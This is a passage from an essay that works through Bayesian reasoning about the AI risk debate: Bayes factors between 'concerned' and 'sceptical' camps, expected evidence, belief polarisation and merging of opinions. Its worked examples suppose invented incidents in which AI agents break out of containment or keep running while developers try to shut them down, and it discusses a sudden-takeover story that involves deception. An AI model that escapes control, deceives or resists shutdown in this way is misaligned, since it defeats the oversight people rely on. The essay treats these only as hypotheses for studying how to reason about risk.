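At even odds, the break-out has a 46% chance of happening. If it happens, the total change is 0.388 bits. If it doesn't, the weights and the odds move the other way, and the total change is 0.241 bits. The expected change is 0.46 × 0.388 + 0.54 × 0.241, or about 0.31 bits. About 0.019 bits of that concern which camp is right, and 0.290 bits (again 94%) concern which sub-scenario is right given the camp.

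*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to plan scientific experiments. A language model suggests types of equation that might describe an unknown system, such as the effect of a drug on an enzyme. A separate program estimates the unknown constants in each equation and works out how well each type explains the data. Suppose the drug might either compete with the molecule the enzyme acts on or attach elsewhere on the enzyme. The equations for these two possibilities may fit the early measurements equally well, but they predict different reaction rates once the scientist adds a large amount of the molecule.

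That experiment is chosen for information that helps distinguish between types of equation. Other experiments mostly pin down the constants within a type. Yuh and colleagues choose the experiment with the highest sum of the two kinds of information, and they report that this works better than using either kind alone. *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments* (2019) uses the same sum and attributes it to a 1975 paper by Borth.

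The sum is a sensible target if the aim is an accurate model, which needs both the right equation and the right constants. Someone who wants to settle a dispute between the camps should instead look for observations with a high information value about the camps, even if those observations reveal nothing about sub-scenarios.

Designers of experiments sometimes complain about such observations. *GPdoemd* (2018), which describes software for choosing between rival models, discusses criteria that reward "lumping", where the models in a group make nearly the same prediction. The result may show that one group is more accurate than another, but it can't distinguish the models within a group, which is frustrating for a scientist who needs a single winning model. In the AI debate, the ideal test of the camps would be an event that every concerned sub-scenario made likely and every sceptical one made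 unlikely.

### Does evidence mostly move weight within camps?

The 94% depends heavily on how finely one divides the camps, so it gives less support than it seems to for the general thesis that evidence about AI mostly shifts probability among the sub-scenarios within each camp and barely affects the dispute between them. If that thesis were true of the evidence itself, people on both sides could treat most news as relevant only within their own camp.

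Suppose someone splits one sub-scenario into several versions. The versions' weights must add up to the original weight. Their likelihoods, averaged in proportion to those weights, must equal the original likelihood, because together the versions make up the original sub-scenario.

The split replaces one entry in the camp's weighted average with several that add up to the same amount, so it doesn't change the camp's likelihood, the Bayes factor between camps or the new odds.

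Splitting a sub-scenario into versions can only raise the within-camp term or leave it the same. The chain rule applies to a sub-scenario and its versions just as it does to a camp and its sub-scenarios. The split therefore adds one new term to the total, equal to the sub-scenario's new overall probability times the relative entropy among its versions. Relative entropy is never negative, so the new term can't reduce the total. It is zero only if all the versions with any weight had the same likelihood, because then the evidence doesn't change their proportions. Baez and Fritz prove the additivity behind this argument for any chain of steps that each group finer possibilities into coarser ones.

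For example, the camp "capable AI kept in hand by ordinary engineering" can be split into two equally weighted versions. In the first, companies give their agents wide access early, and the break-out has a likelihood of 0.95. In the second, companies keep agents behind strict barriers, and the likelihood is 0.45. The camp's average likelihood is still 0.7, but the within-camp term rises from 0.366 to 0.402 bits even though no one has learned anything more about AI.

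| Slicing | Between camps (bits) | Within camps (bits) | Share within camps | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each camp is a single block | 0.022 | 0 | 0% | 1.42 |
| Three sub-scenarios per camp | 0.022 | 0.366 | 94% | 1.42 |
| The same, with ordinary engineering in two versions | 0.022 | 0.402 | 95% | 1.42 |
| Every sub-scenario split by whether the break-out happens | 0.022 | 1.098 | 98% | 1.42 |

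In the last row, the versions are stories such as "ordinary engineering works, and the break-out happens" and "ordinary engineering works, and the break-out doesn't happen", so every likelihood is 1 or 0. The total is then log₂(1/0.46) = 1.12 bits, which no finer slicing can exceed because no likelihood is greater than 1. Such stories are useless for forecasting, but the arithmetic allows them.

In fairness to the thesis, some choices barely affect the share. If we merge the two less successful sub-scenarios in each camp, leaving two per camp, the share is still 94%, because most of the within-camp movement in the example comes from the gap between each camp's leading story and the rest. But someone who treats each camp as a single block would get a share of 0% for the same event, without making a mistake.

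The share also depends on the starting odds. It is 98% for Ben, who starts with 10% on the concerned camp, because his camp odds can move less in absolute terms and he puts more weight on the sceptical camp, where the sub-scenarios shifted most.

The Bayes factor is a more stable measure. It is 1.42 under every slicing in the table, and it is the same for Anna, Ben and anyone else who accepts the weights and likelihoods. But it does depend on the weights. For a sceptic who puts 0.8 on a stall in capabilities and 0.1 on each of the other two stories, the sceptical camp's likelihood is 0.04 + 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.12. The Bayes factor is then 4.5, and a 10% credence in the concerned camp rises to 33%. People who call themselves sceptics can therefore differ a good deal in how much the break-out should move them towards the concerned camp.

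The thesis is partly right, but the percentage doesn't express it well. In the example, the Bayes factor is close to 1 because each camp gives heavy weight to a sub-scenario that made the break-out likely. That depends on the particular weights and the particular event, so it has to be checked each time.

### When an event separates the camps

Now take a different invented event: an AI system keeps operating outside its developers' control for months while they try hard to shut it down. Call it the runaway. The old weights stay as they were, and the likelihoods are these:

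| Camp | Sub-scenario | Old weight | Likelihood | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Sudden takeover | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Concerned | Gradually worsening misbehaviour | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| Concerned | Misuse or slow loss of control | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Sceptical | Capabilities stall | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Sceptical | Capable AI kept in hand by ordinary engineering | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
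| Sceptical | Alignment turns out easy | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The camp likelihoods are 0.41 and 0.03, so the Bayes factor is nearly 14, and even odds between the camps become about 93 to 7 in favor of the first. The between-camp change is 0.641 bits and the average within-camp change is 0.214 bits, so only 25% of the total change is within camps.

After the runaway, the concerned camp's weights move about as much as they did after the break-out (0.204 bits against 0.197), but the sceptical camp is affected differently. Under the ordinary engineering story, troubles like the break-out are expected and contained. The runaway is a failure of containment, which all three sceptical stories imply is unlikely. Ordinary engineering still ends with 83% of the sceptical camp's weight, but the camp as a whole has lost most of its probability.

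A single sub-scenario can limit how far an event moves the odds against its camp. If the sub-scenario has weight w within the camp and the event has likelihood l under it, the camp's overall likelihood is at least w × l. The other camp's likelihood is at most 1, so the Bayes factor against the first camp is at most 1 ÷ (w × l). For the break-out, ordinary engineering alone contributes 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which limits the factor to about 2.9, even if the concerned camp had been certain that the break-out would happen. For the runaway, the same sub-scenario contributes only 0.025, which raises the limit to 40.

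A large between-camp update therefore needs two things:

- Every sub-scenario with substantial weight in the losing camp must make the event unlikely. One exception is enough to prevent a large shift.
- The winning camp must make it much more likely on average. If the runaway had a likelihood of 0.04 under the concerned camp, the factor would be only 1.3, however shocking the event was.

How much weight moves within a camp depends on how much that camp's own likelihoods differ from one another. They can differ a lot or a little whether or not the odds between the camps change.

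Astronomy has a case of each kind. Costa discusses two planets whose motion didn't fit the predictions of Newton's theory of gravity. An unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune, would explain the anomaly in Uranus's motion. Probability moved to a version of Newton's theory with one more planet, and the theory survived. Astronomers tried the same remedy for Mercury and proposed a planet closer to the Sun, but observations left little room for it. Einstein's general relativity gave Mercury's anomaly a high probability without any adjustable parameters. No version of Newton's theory with much weight had made the anomaly likely, so the odds moved decisively to general relativity.

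The analogy is limited because Newton's theory and general relativity each imply fairly exact numbers for a planet's orbit, so astronomers could calculate the likelihoods, but the 0.05 for the runaway under ordinary engineering is a guess. If a defender of that story thinks 0.2 is more accurate, the sceptical camp's likelihood rises to 0.105 and the Bayes factor falls from nearly 14 to about 4. Evidence that strongly favours one camp over another often depends on small likelihoods, and people are bad at telling 5% from 20% in situations that have never occurred, so we can be more confident in the direction of this update than in its size.

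### What the absence of an event would have shown

The break-out had a probability of 0.54 under the concerned camp and 0.38 under the sceptical camp, so the probabilities of no break-out were 0.46 and 0.62. If it had not happened, the Bayes factor would have been 0.46/0.62 = 0.74, and even odds between the concerned and sceptical camps would have become about 43 to 57.

If one camp gives an event a higher probability than the other does, it must give the event's absence a lower probability. So a camp that gains weight when the event happens would have lost weight if it had not. The average of the camp's new weight over both outcomes, in proportion to their probabilities, equals its starting weight: 0.46 × 58.7% + 0.54 × 42.6% = 50%.

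*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave this rule the name used in the AI risk debate. Its example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. In those trials, a bad life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a good life, because witches were said to try to appear virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison also counted as proof. Someone who watched a single trial would have seen only one branch of the argument, which might have looked reasonable.

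People in either camp can read any outcome as support for their view. A concerned person may take a break-out as proof that AI systems are dangerous, and a clean record as proof that they are hiding it. This is partly right, because a clean record does support the sudden takeover story, which includes deception. If the break-out hadn't happened, that story's weight within the concerned camp would have risen from 0.3 to 0.52. But the concerned camp's total weight would still have fallen, because its other sub-scenarios made a break-out more likely than the sceptical camp did.

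On the other side, a sceptic may take a contained break-out as proof that engineers can cope, and a clean record as proof that alignment is easy. With the example's numbers, the contained break-out multiplies the odds in favour of the sceptical camp by 0.70 and the clean record multiplies them by 1.35. The sceptic can claim the second of these but not both. (Different weights could reverse the pair, but no set of weights makes both factors greater than 1.)

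Gubitosi and colleagues describe a similar habit in cosmology. Inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, has many versions that predict a wide range of measurements. They report that when data from the Planck satellite and the BICEP2 experiment appeared to contradict each other, people advertised both as proof of inflation.

They think the ordinary Bayes factor is too lenient towards such flexible theories. A theory with a sharp prediction loses support exponentially as the data move away from it. A theory that allows a wide range of results gets a much milder penalty, roughly in proportion to the width of the range, so it can be safer to make no specific prediction. They propose asking how well a theory would have done with different data, and lowering the prior probability of theories that would have done about equally well with almost any data. They applied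 their measure to 85 versions of inflation and found a rather low upper limit on the predictivity of the whole paradigm.

Their question is a good one for both camps, and for a yes-or-no event, the probability each camp gave to the event not happening already answers it. The extra penalty is harder to justify because it would lower a camp's odds for being vague about the near future, while the camp's main claim is about whether catastrophe is likely in the end. A camp can be right about that without predicting much about next year's incidents. The ordinary rule gives such a camp no credit for an incident it considered no more likely than its rival did, and that seems to be penalty enough.

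### Predictable updates

The conservation rule allows people to predict which way their view will probably move, though it is sometimes misread as ruling this out. It requires only that the average change they expect be zero. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page with the same title as Yudkowsky's essay, says that a low probability of strong evidence in one direction must be balanced by a high probability of weak evidence in the other.

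The runaway is a case like this, with a 22% chance of happening at even odds between the camps. If it happens, the weight on the concerned camp rises to 93%, and if it doesn't, the weight falls to 38%. Someone can therefore rationally expect, with 78% confidence, to become somewhat less concerned. Watching for the runaway yields an expected 0.175 bits about which camp is right, compared with 0.019 for the break-out, even though the runaway probably won't happen.

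A person can also predict that they will probably become more concerned. Suppose a likely event has a probability of 0.95 under the concerned camp and 0.85 under the sceptical camp. Someone who gives the camps equal weight has a 90% chance of seeing the event, which would raise their weight on the concerned camp slightly, to about 53%. There is a 10% chance that the event doesn't happen, which would lower that weight to 25%, so the expected weight remains 50%.

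Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AI risk in a 2023 essay. He had noticed that many people became much more worried about AI each time a more capable model came out, although they could have predicted that better models were coming. If they expected to be more worried after seeing the next model, they already had a reason to be more worried.

He also gives limits on how much people should expect their views to change. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Otherwise those increases alone would make their expected future credence higher than their present credence. A person who puts 1% on catastrophe should therefore think it no more than 50% likely that they will ever reach 2%.

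Carlsmith thinks people should generally expect to move towards what they believe, so those who consider a catastrophe unlikely should expect to become less worried over time. If they repeatedly become more worried, that is a warning sign. He makes an exception when the small risk depends on something likely but uncertain, such as human-level AI arriving by a certain date. People may then learn first that the AI has arrived, which raises their estimate of the risk, and only later that it is safe.

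Ben's case shows how the limit applies to camps. The runaway would raise his weight on the concerned camp from 10% to about 60%, a sixfold increase, so he can't consistently give himself more than about a one-sixth chance of ending up there. His own likelihoods give the runaway a probability of 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.068. If he privately expects something like the runaway within a few years, either his 10% weight on the concerned camp or his 0.03 likelihood for the runaway outside it is too low.

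## Why a camp can gain while the probability of catastrophe falls

The odds between the camps measure which broad position looks better, but most people who ask about AI risk want to know the *catastrophe probability*. This is the overall probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, averaged over all the sub-scenarios. The two quantities differ because the concerned camp can be right even if no catastrophe happens, and the sceptical camp allows a small chance of one.

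To calculate the probability of catastrophe, we also need the chance of catastrophe if each sub-scenario is true. The table below adds invented values for these chances to the break-out example, for an observer who starts at even odds between the camps. We assume that the break-out doesn't change these chances once we know which sub-scenario is true. The last two columns show each sub-scenario's overall probability multiplied by its chance of catastrophe.

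| Sub-scenario | Chance of catastrophe | Overall probability before | Overall probability after | Catastrophe by this route, before | Catastrophe by this route, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 0.5 | 15% | 6.5% | 7.50% | 3.26% |
| Gradually worsening misbehaviour | 0.2 | 25% | 43.5% | 5.00% | 8.70% |
| Misuse or slow loss of control | 0.1 | 10% | 8.7% | 1.00% | 0.87% |
| Capabilities stall | 0.001 | 20% | 2.2% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
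| Ordinary engineering | 0.02 | 25% | 38.0% | 0.50% | 0.76% |
| Alignment turns out easy | 0.005 | 5% | 1.1% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 14.0% | 13.6% |

The chance of catastrophe falls from 27% to about 22% within the concerned camp and rises from 1.1% to 1.9% within the sceptical camp. The evenly split observer's estimate falls from 14.0% to 13.6%, even though the break-out raised the observer's weight on the concerned camp from 50% to 59%.

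The probability of catastrophe fell because sudden takeover, the most lethal sub-scenario, lost more than half its probability, as a clumsy break-out was unlikely under it. Most of the concerned camp's gain went to gradual misbehaviour, which is harmful but less often fatal. The shift between camps alone would have raised the estimate to 16.3%, but shifts within the concerned camp lowered it by 3.0 points and shifts within the sceptical camp raised it by 0.3.

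An event raises the probability of catastrophe only if it is more likely in worlds that end in catastrophe than in worlds that don't. In the example, the break-out has a probability of 0.445 in worlds that end in catastrophe and 0.462 in the others. It is therefore very weak evidence against catastrophe, but modest evidence for the camp that worries about catastrophe. If the break-out hadn't happened, that camp's probability would have fallen and the probability of catastrophe would have risen to 14.4%.

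The drop is less than half a percentage point, so a small change in the assumptions could reverse it. If gradual misbehaviour had a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 20%, the same event would have raised the observer's estimate from 15.3% to 15.8%. The result depends even more on the assumption that the event leaves each sub-scenario's chance of catastrophe unchanged. A break-out might frighten companies into better security, and if that cut the chance of catastrophe under gradual misbehaviour from 20% to 15%, the estimate would end at 11.4%. The example shows that a camp can gain while the probability of catastrophe falls, but not that real incidents usually work this way.

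### What a shift inside a camp changes

An update within a camp matters even though the camp itself remains. A concerned person whose probability of catastrophe falls from 27% to 22% has become less worried, and a commentator whose estimate fell after an alarming incident may have reasoned well.

The update also changes which precautions make sense. Sudden takeover accounted for 53% of the observer's catastrophe probability before the break-out and 24% after it, while the share from gradual misbehaviour rose from 36% to 64%. The total has barely moved, but the case for spending on incident reporting, containment and repair is now much stronger relative to the case for guarding against sudden takeover. A sceptic who counted on a stall had little reason to pay for containment, but after moving towards ordinary engineering has good reason to want the engineers well funded.

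The first break-out also changes what the sceptical camp expects over the next few years. If incidents are independent within each sub-scenario, the camp's probability of a second break-out rises from 38% to 65%, so a sceptic who has updated on the first would not be astonished by a second.

How the probability of catastrophe changes depends on the starting odds between the camps. Anna puts 70% on the concerned camp and Ben puts 10%, and we assume they agree on every weight, likelihood and chance of catastrophe. The break-out raises both their probabilities for the concerned camp, but Anna's probability of catastrophe falls from 19.2% to 17.2% while Ben's rises from 3.7% to 4.6%. Ben's estimate depends mainly on whether the concerned camp is right. Anna already thinks it probably is, so hers depends more on which concerned story is true. With these numbers, the break-out makes people more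 worried about catastrophe if they start below about 42% on the concerned camp, and less worried if they start above that.

### Opposite reactions to the same event

Anna and Ben both moved towards the same camp because they shared a Bayes factor. People who agree on the likelihoods but weight the views within each camp differently can disagree even about which camp the event favours.

Suppose Clara and Dan both accept all six likelihoods for the break-out. Clara puts 0.8 of the sceptical camp's weight on a stall, as did the earlier sceptic whose Bayes factor was 4.5 in favour of the concerned camp. Dan puts 0.8 of the concerned camp's weight on sudden takeover and 0.8 of the sceptical camp's weight on ordinary engineering, with 0.1 on each remaining story. His likelihoods are 0.28 for the concerned camp and 0.575 for the sceptical camp, so his Bayes factor is 0.49, which favours the sceptics.

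Clara and Dan both read the evidence correctly, but whether they move apart or closer together depends on where they start. If Clara starts at 70% on the concerned camp and Dan at 30%, she rises to 91% and he falls to 17%. If they start the other way round, Clara rises from 30% to 66% and Dan falls from 70% to 53%, so the gap narrows and Clara ends up above Dan.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows when two people can rationally see the same evidence and each become surer of their original, opposing views. Psychologists had usually treated this as a plain error. Jern and colleagues agree that it is an error if the hypothesis alone fixes the probability of the evidence. Two people who accept those probabilities must then update in the same direction, so their beliefs can't move in opposite directions, whether apart or toward each other. But if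 something besides the hypothesis also affects the evidence, and the two people hold different views about it, their beliefs can move in either of these ways. Any structure that allows one allows the other, so it is inconsistent to call convergence reasonable and divergence always irrational.

One of their cases has the same structure as a pair of camps. A patient has one of four diseases, which fall into two classes, and the treatment depends only on the class. Two doctors agree on the classes and on the accuracy of a test, which names the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong disease 10% of the time. They disagree about how common the diseases are. The patient takes the test twice, and it names disease 1 once and disease 4 once.

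| Disease | Class | Dr A's starting probability | Dr B's starting probability | Likelihood of the two results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 2 | First | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Second | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Second | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Dr A initially gives the second class a probability of 65%, and Dr B gives it 35%. The results can't both be right, and Dr A thinks disease 4 is far more common than disease 1, so Dr A mostly discounts the result that indicates disease 1. Dr B does the reverse. After updating, Dr A gives the second class 82% and Dr B gives it 18%.

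Two ideal reasoners can move apart under many different sets of probabilities. When Jern and colleagues drew the probabilities at random, 20,000 times for each set-up, this happened in 4.8% to 11.7% of the trials.

Jern and colleagues also reinterpret a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous that closely resembles the AI debate. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and the opponents became more certain that it isn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns even in a safe plant and taken the containment as confirmation, while the opponents saw any breakdown as a sign that a plant is unsafe. They claim only that nobody can rule this explanation out, because Plous didn't record what his participants assumed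 beforehand.

### Whether real polarisation is reasonable

To better control people's assumptions, Jern and colleagues ran a version of the doctors' problem with 417 online participants, who saw a chart of how common each disease was and then two conflicting test results. Among those who also had to choose which result was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain of their first diagnosis when the chart made that the right response, compared with 22% in a control group, but most still didn't give that response. Among participants who didn't have to choose, the most common response in the same condition was to become less certain.

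In *Troubles with Bayesianism*, Mandelbaum (2018) argues that models like these make people look rational when they aren't. He focuses on a study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime, and both sides became more convinced of their original views. One of Jern and colleagues' explanations assumes that participants believe bias affects the research and the consensus is against them. Mandelbaum doubts the assumption about consensus, since people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. But the consensus in the model is among experts, and many people think the experts are against them. Jern and colleagues also offer a second explanation that needs neither assumption.

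A 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson supports Mandelbaum's case better. Participants read a fake article reporting proof that the New Testament's authors knew Jesus was not the son of God. Some believers accepted the article as true, and their faith became stronger. Mandelbaum argues that no choice of starting probabilities can explain why someone would accept evidence against a belief and then hold it more firmly. He attributes such cases to a "psychological immune system" that protects the beliefs people identify with. Such a system would also explain why, in several of these studies, only people with strong views moved apart, a pattern that Jern and colleagues concede their models can't account for.

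In *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, Haydar (2025) replies that Mandelbaum generalises from unusual cases. People often moderate their political views when they meet opposing information. Partisans also gave noticeably more moderate answers when researchers offered small payments for correct ones, so some of the polarisation in surveys may come from people cheering for their side rather than reporting their beliefs.

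Mandelbaum's account probably fits much of the AI debate, where many participants have built careers and friendships around one camp. The example of Clara and Dan shows only that opposite reactions to an incident can be reasonable. To know whether two real people reacted reasonably, we would need their weights from before the incident, which hardly anyone has published.

Some patterns of updating are irrational whatever the weights. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin lands on red, black or green. This breaks the conservation rule, which also applies to Clara and Dan. Their views can move apart after the break-out, but neither could have expected beforehand that their own view would, on average, move in the direction it did.

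Under the standard Bayesian theory's conservation rule, rational people cannot foresee which way their beliefs will shift. Kevin Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that this is a serious limit, since real polarisation is often predictable. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* he gives the example of Nathan, who has no political opinions and is about to move to a liberal university in a liberal city. If Nathan can foresee that he will become more liberal, the standard theory implies that he should be more liberal already. Dorst concludes that the standard theory is too strict. A forum reply, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, defends the conservation rule.

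### Why today's estimate should match the expected future one

Carlsmith's 2023 essay takes the standard theory as given and asks what the conservation rule implies for people who expect better AI. His example is GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model. Suppose a person gives it an 80% chance of being "scary smart", and would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

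Few people do this calculation. Carlsmith worries that because the future model feels abstract, people guess that a scary GPT-6 would raise their probability of catastrophe to only 20%, and they report 18% today. When the model arrives, they have a gut reaction to it and go to 50%, even though they had thought such a model 80% likely all along. They would also lose money by betting on their earlier guess. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe. Before the release, they would agree to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, because they expect to value it at $20 in that case. When the model arrives, they value the ticket at $50, so they expect to lose $20 on the sale.

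Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% if such AI did arrive. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify. He soon raised his 5% estimate to more than 10%.

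All this assumes that the later reaction deserves trust, and sometimes it doesn't. Someone afraid of flying knows that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now. Carlsmith says that whether to trust a later reaction is a judgement call. For AI, he mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more. He insists that this must apply in both directions, so he should also trust a future self who finds an advanced system less frightening than expected.

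The same constraint applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99% should think it less than 1% likely that they will ever drop to 99%. A sceptic at one in a thousand who is waiting for a paper in *Nature* should ask how likely such a paper is. If it is 10% likely within a few years and would take them above 1%, that possibility alone contributes one in a thousand to their current probability.

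### When people can foresee growing more worried

Some predictable increases in worry are legitimate. Carlsmith's clearest example comes from the AI researcher Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is now 8%. They can be 80% confident that in a mile they will see no sign and their risk will rise to 10%, even though they will probably survive.

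The sceptical camp in our example is in a similar position. It puts 0.4 on a stall, under which catastrophe is almost impossible. If capabilities improve until a stall is ruled out, and nothing else is learned, the camp's probability of catastrophe rises from 1.1% to 1.75%. A sceptic can expect this rise with 60% confidence and remain a sceptic. But if a sceptic's estimate reaches 20% after only the expected progress, the absence of a stall explains less than one percentage point of the rise.

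The river case works only because the passengers can't tell a big waterfall from a small one until they reach it. If they could hear the difference from a mile away, they should expect reassuring evidence early, since the waterfall is probably small. It isn't clear how closely AI resembles the river case. Sudden takeover, with its deception, comes close, but gradual misbehaviour should produce plenty of evidence along the way. Carlsmith expects some useful clues, and he objects to people who treat bad news as evidence for catastrophe but accept only theoretical arguments as reassurance.

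Carlsmith also warns against using these rules to defend an old number. If someone once said 0.00002% and now feels closer to 20%, the earlier figure may have been far too low. They could reason that such a large change must be a mistake, because they should have been almost certain it would never happen, but few people who give such figures have worked out what they expect to believe later. He advises saying "oops" and moving to the better estimate.

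## What happens as evidence accumulates

One break-out multiplies the odds between the camps by only 1.42. A long record of break-outs may be enough to decide between them, depending mostly on how similar the two camps' best-fitting sub-scenarios are.

### The mixture bound

The limit that a single sub-scenario sets on its camp's likelihood holds for a whole record of events as well as for one, because the other terms in the weighted sum can't be negative:

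camp likelihood ≥ weight of a sub-scenario × likelihood of that sub-scenario

Suppose a camp gives a weight of 5% to a sub-scenario that predicts events well. The camp's likelihood is then at least a twentieth of the sub-scenario's, however many events occur. But a sub-scenario that predicts poorly keeps falling further behind. If one sub-scenario gives each break-out a probability of 0.4 and another gives it 0.8, the likelihood of the first is lower by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096, after twelve break-outs.

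The bound also shows that if a story with 5% of a camp's weight predicted the whole record, and the camp's other stories made that record very improbable, the camp gets about a twentieth of the credit the story would get alone.

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky recommends picturing more than one way the future could go rather than relying on one prediction. The bound gives a good reason to do this, because the extra loss is limited if the true story has even a small weight and unlimited if it has none. But he also prefers to ask whether a possibility is allowed or prohibited, and a mixture needs probabilities, since two stories can both allow a break-out while one gives it a probability of 0.05 and the other 0.8.

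### Where the odds settle

Now suppose that each camp contains a sub-scenario that predicts the record equally well, and better than everything else on either list. As events pile up, the other sub-scenarios' contributions shrink towards nothing. The two surviving stories have the same likelihood, which cancels:

settled odds = starting odds × (weight on the concerned camp's surviving story ÷ weight on the sceptical camp's surviving story)

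Suppose gradually worsening misbehaviour and ordinary engineering gave break-outs exactly the same probability. Clara, who expects a stall if the sceptical camp is right, puts a weight of 0.5 on gradual misbehaviour and 0.1 on ordinary engineering, so her odds on the concerned camp settle at 5 times their starting value. Dan's weights are 0.1 and 0.8, so his odds settle at one eighth of their starting value. If Clara starts at 70% on the concerned camp and Dan at 30%, she ends up near 92% and he ends up near 5%.

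Another hundred break-outs would not change either of their views. Their remaining disagreement comes from the weights they chose before the first event. This is uncomfortable because the researchers surveyed by Clarke and colleagues had little confidence in their own weights.

### Twelve break-outs

In the invented example, a break-out has probability 0.8 under gradual misbehaviour and 0.7 under ordinary engineering, the two leading sub-scenarios. These probabilities differ slightly, so the odds keep moving, though slowly. The table assumes that a break-out happens on every occasion, and that occasions are independent once the sub-scenario is fixed.

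| Break-outs in a row | Concerned camp's likelihood | Sceptical camp's likelihood | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.380 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.364 | 0.247 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.172 | 1.58 |
| 6 | 0.132 | 0.059 | 2.24 |
| 12 | 0.0344 | 0.0069 | 4.97 |
| 24 | 0.0024 | 0.0001 | 24.6 |

The second break-out multiplies the odds on the concerned camp by only 1.04, because the first has already moved most of the sceptical camp's weight to ordinary engineering, which makes further break-outs likely. The factor then rises slightly with each new break-out, up to a limit of 0.8/0.7, or 1.14. Twelve break-outs together multiply the odds by about 5. Anna's probability for the concerned camp rises from 70% to 92% and Ben's from 10% to 36%, so the gap between them narrows only from 60 points to 56.

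Even this is generous, because a real record would probably include some occasions without a break-out. The probability of twelve out of twelve is only about 7% if gradual misbehaviour is right and 1.4% if ordinary engineering is. Each occasion without a break-out multiplies the odds between the two stories by 0.2/0.3, which cancels the gain from three break-outs. Ten out of twelve gives a Bayes factor of only 1.7, and nine out of twelve leaves the odds almost unchanged.

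If gradual misbehaviour is true, each occasion provides an average of 0.037 bits of evidence for it, which is the relative entropy between a 0.8 chance and a 0.7 chance. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes 4.3 bits, so it would typically require more than a hundred independent occasions.

### Incidents that share a cause

Real incidents are seldom independent. Suppose one flaw in a widely used piece of testing software lets the agents out in all twelve tests. The twelve break-outs then count as one event. If the flaw is as probable under each story as a single break-out was, the Bayes factor goes back to 1.42. If three separate flaws each caused four break-outs, it is 1.58. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of separate causes, which newspaper counts of incidents don't provide.

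The Bayes factor also depends, less visibly, on uncertainty within a sub-scenario. Splitting ordinary engineering into equally weighted wide-access (0.95) and strict-barrier (0.45) versions left the Bayes factor for a single break-out unchanged, but it greatly changes the one for twelve break-outs. The run has a probability of 54% under the wide-access version and almost zero under the strict version, so its probability under ordinary engineering as a whole is 27%, compared with 1.4% before the split. With the split, the record favours the sceptical camp by about 4 to 1.

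A defender of the concerned camp can do the same. If they also split gradual misbehaviour into two equally weighted versions, with break-out probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65, the Bayes factor returns to 1.01. Each camp then has a weight of 0.25 on a version in which break-outs happen 95% of the time, and the odds settle at the ratio of those weights.

So the 5 to 1 depends on each story fixing the break-out rate exactly, and no real story about AI does that. A sceptic who says "I always expected lots of incidents" and a concerned person who says that twelve incidents can't be chance may both be relying on a rate that they never stated. (The split has to be there beforehand, of course. A version with a rate of 0.95 that someone adds after the twelfth break-out is a different matter.)

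### Merging of opinions

A well-known theorem, proved by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, seems to imply that none of this matters in the long run. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* states it clearly. Suppose two people start with different beliefs about an endless stream of observations and both update on it. If the second person gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability for the first, then the first must be certain that their forecasts will merge. This means that the largest gap between their probabilities, across all events in the whole remaining future, shrinks to zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both people must be certain that their forecasts will merge.

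The condition, which mathematicians call *absolute continuity*, is that the parties agree on what is possible. They must agree about the endless stream of events, which is a stronger requirement than agreeing about every finite record. Suppose one person is sure that each occasion brings a break-out with probability 0.8, and another is sure of 0.7. Both give every finite record some chance, but the first is certain that break-outs will happen on 80% of occasions in the long run, and the second gives that no chance. They therefore fail the condition, and can watch the same events forever and still forecast 0.8 and 0.7.

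In the example, the forecasts of two people who are completely certain of opposite camps won't merge, because the two camps' stories have no break-out rate in common. Anna and Ben each give some credence to all six sub-scenarios, so their forecasts of break-outs will merge, and so will their credences in the camps, although this might take a few hundred occasions.

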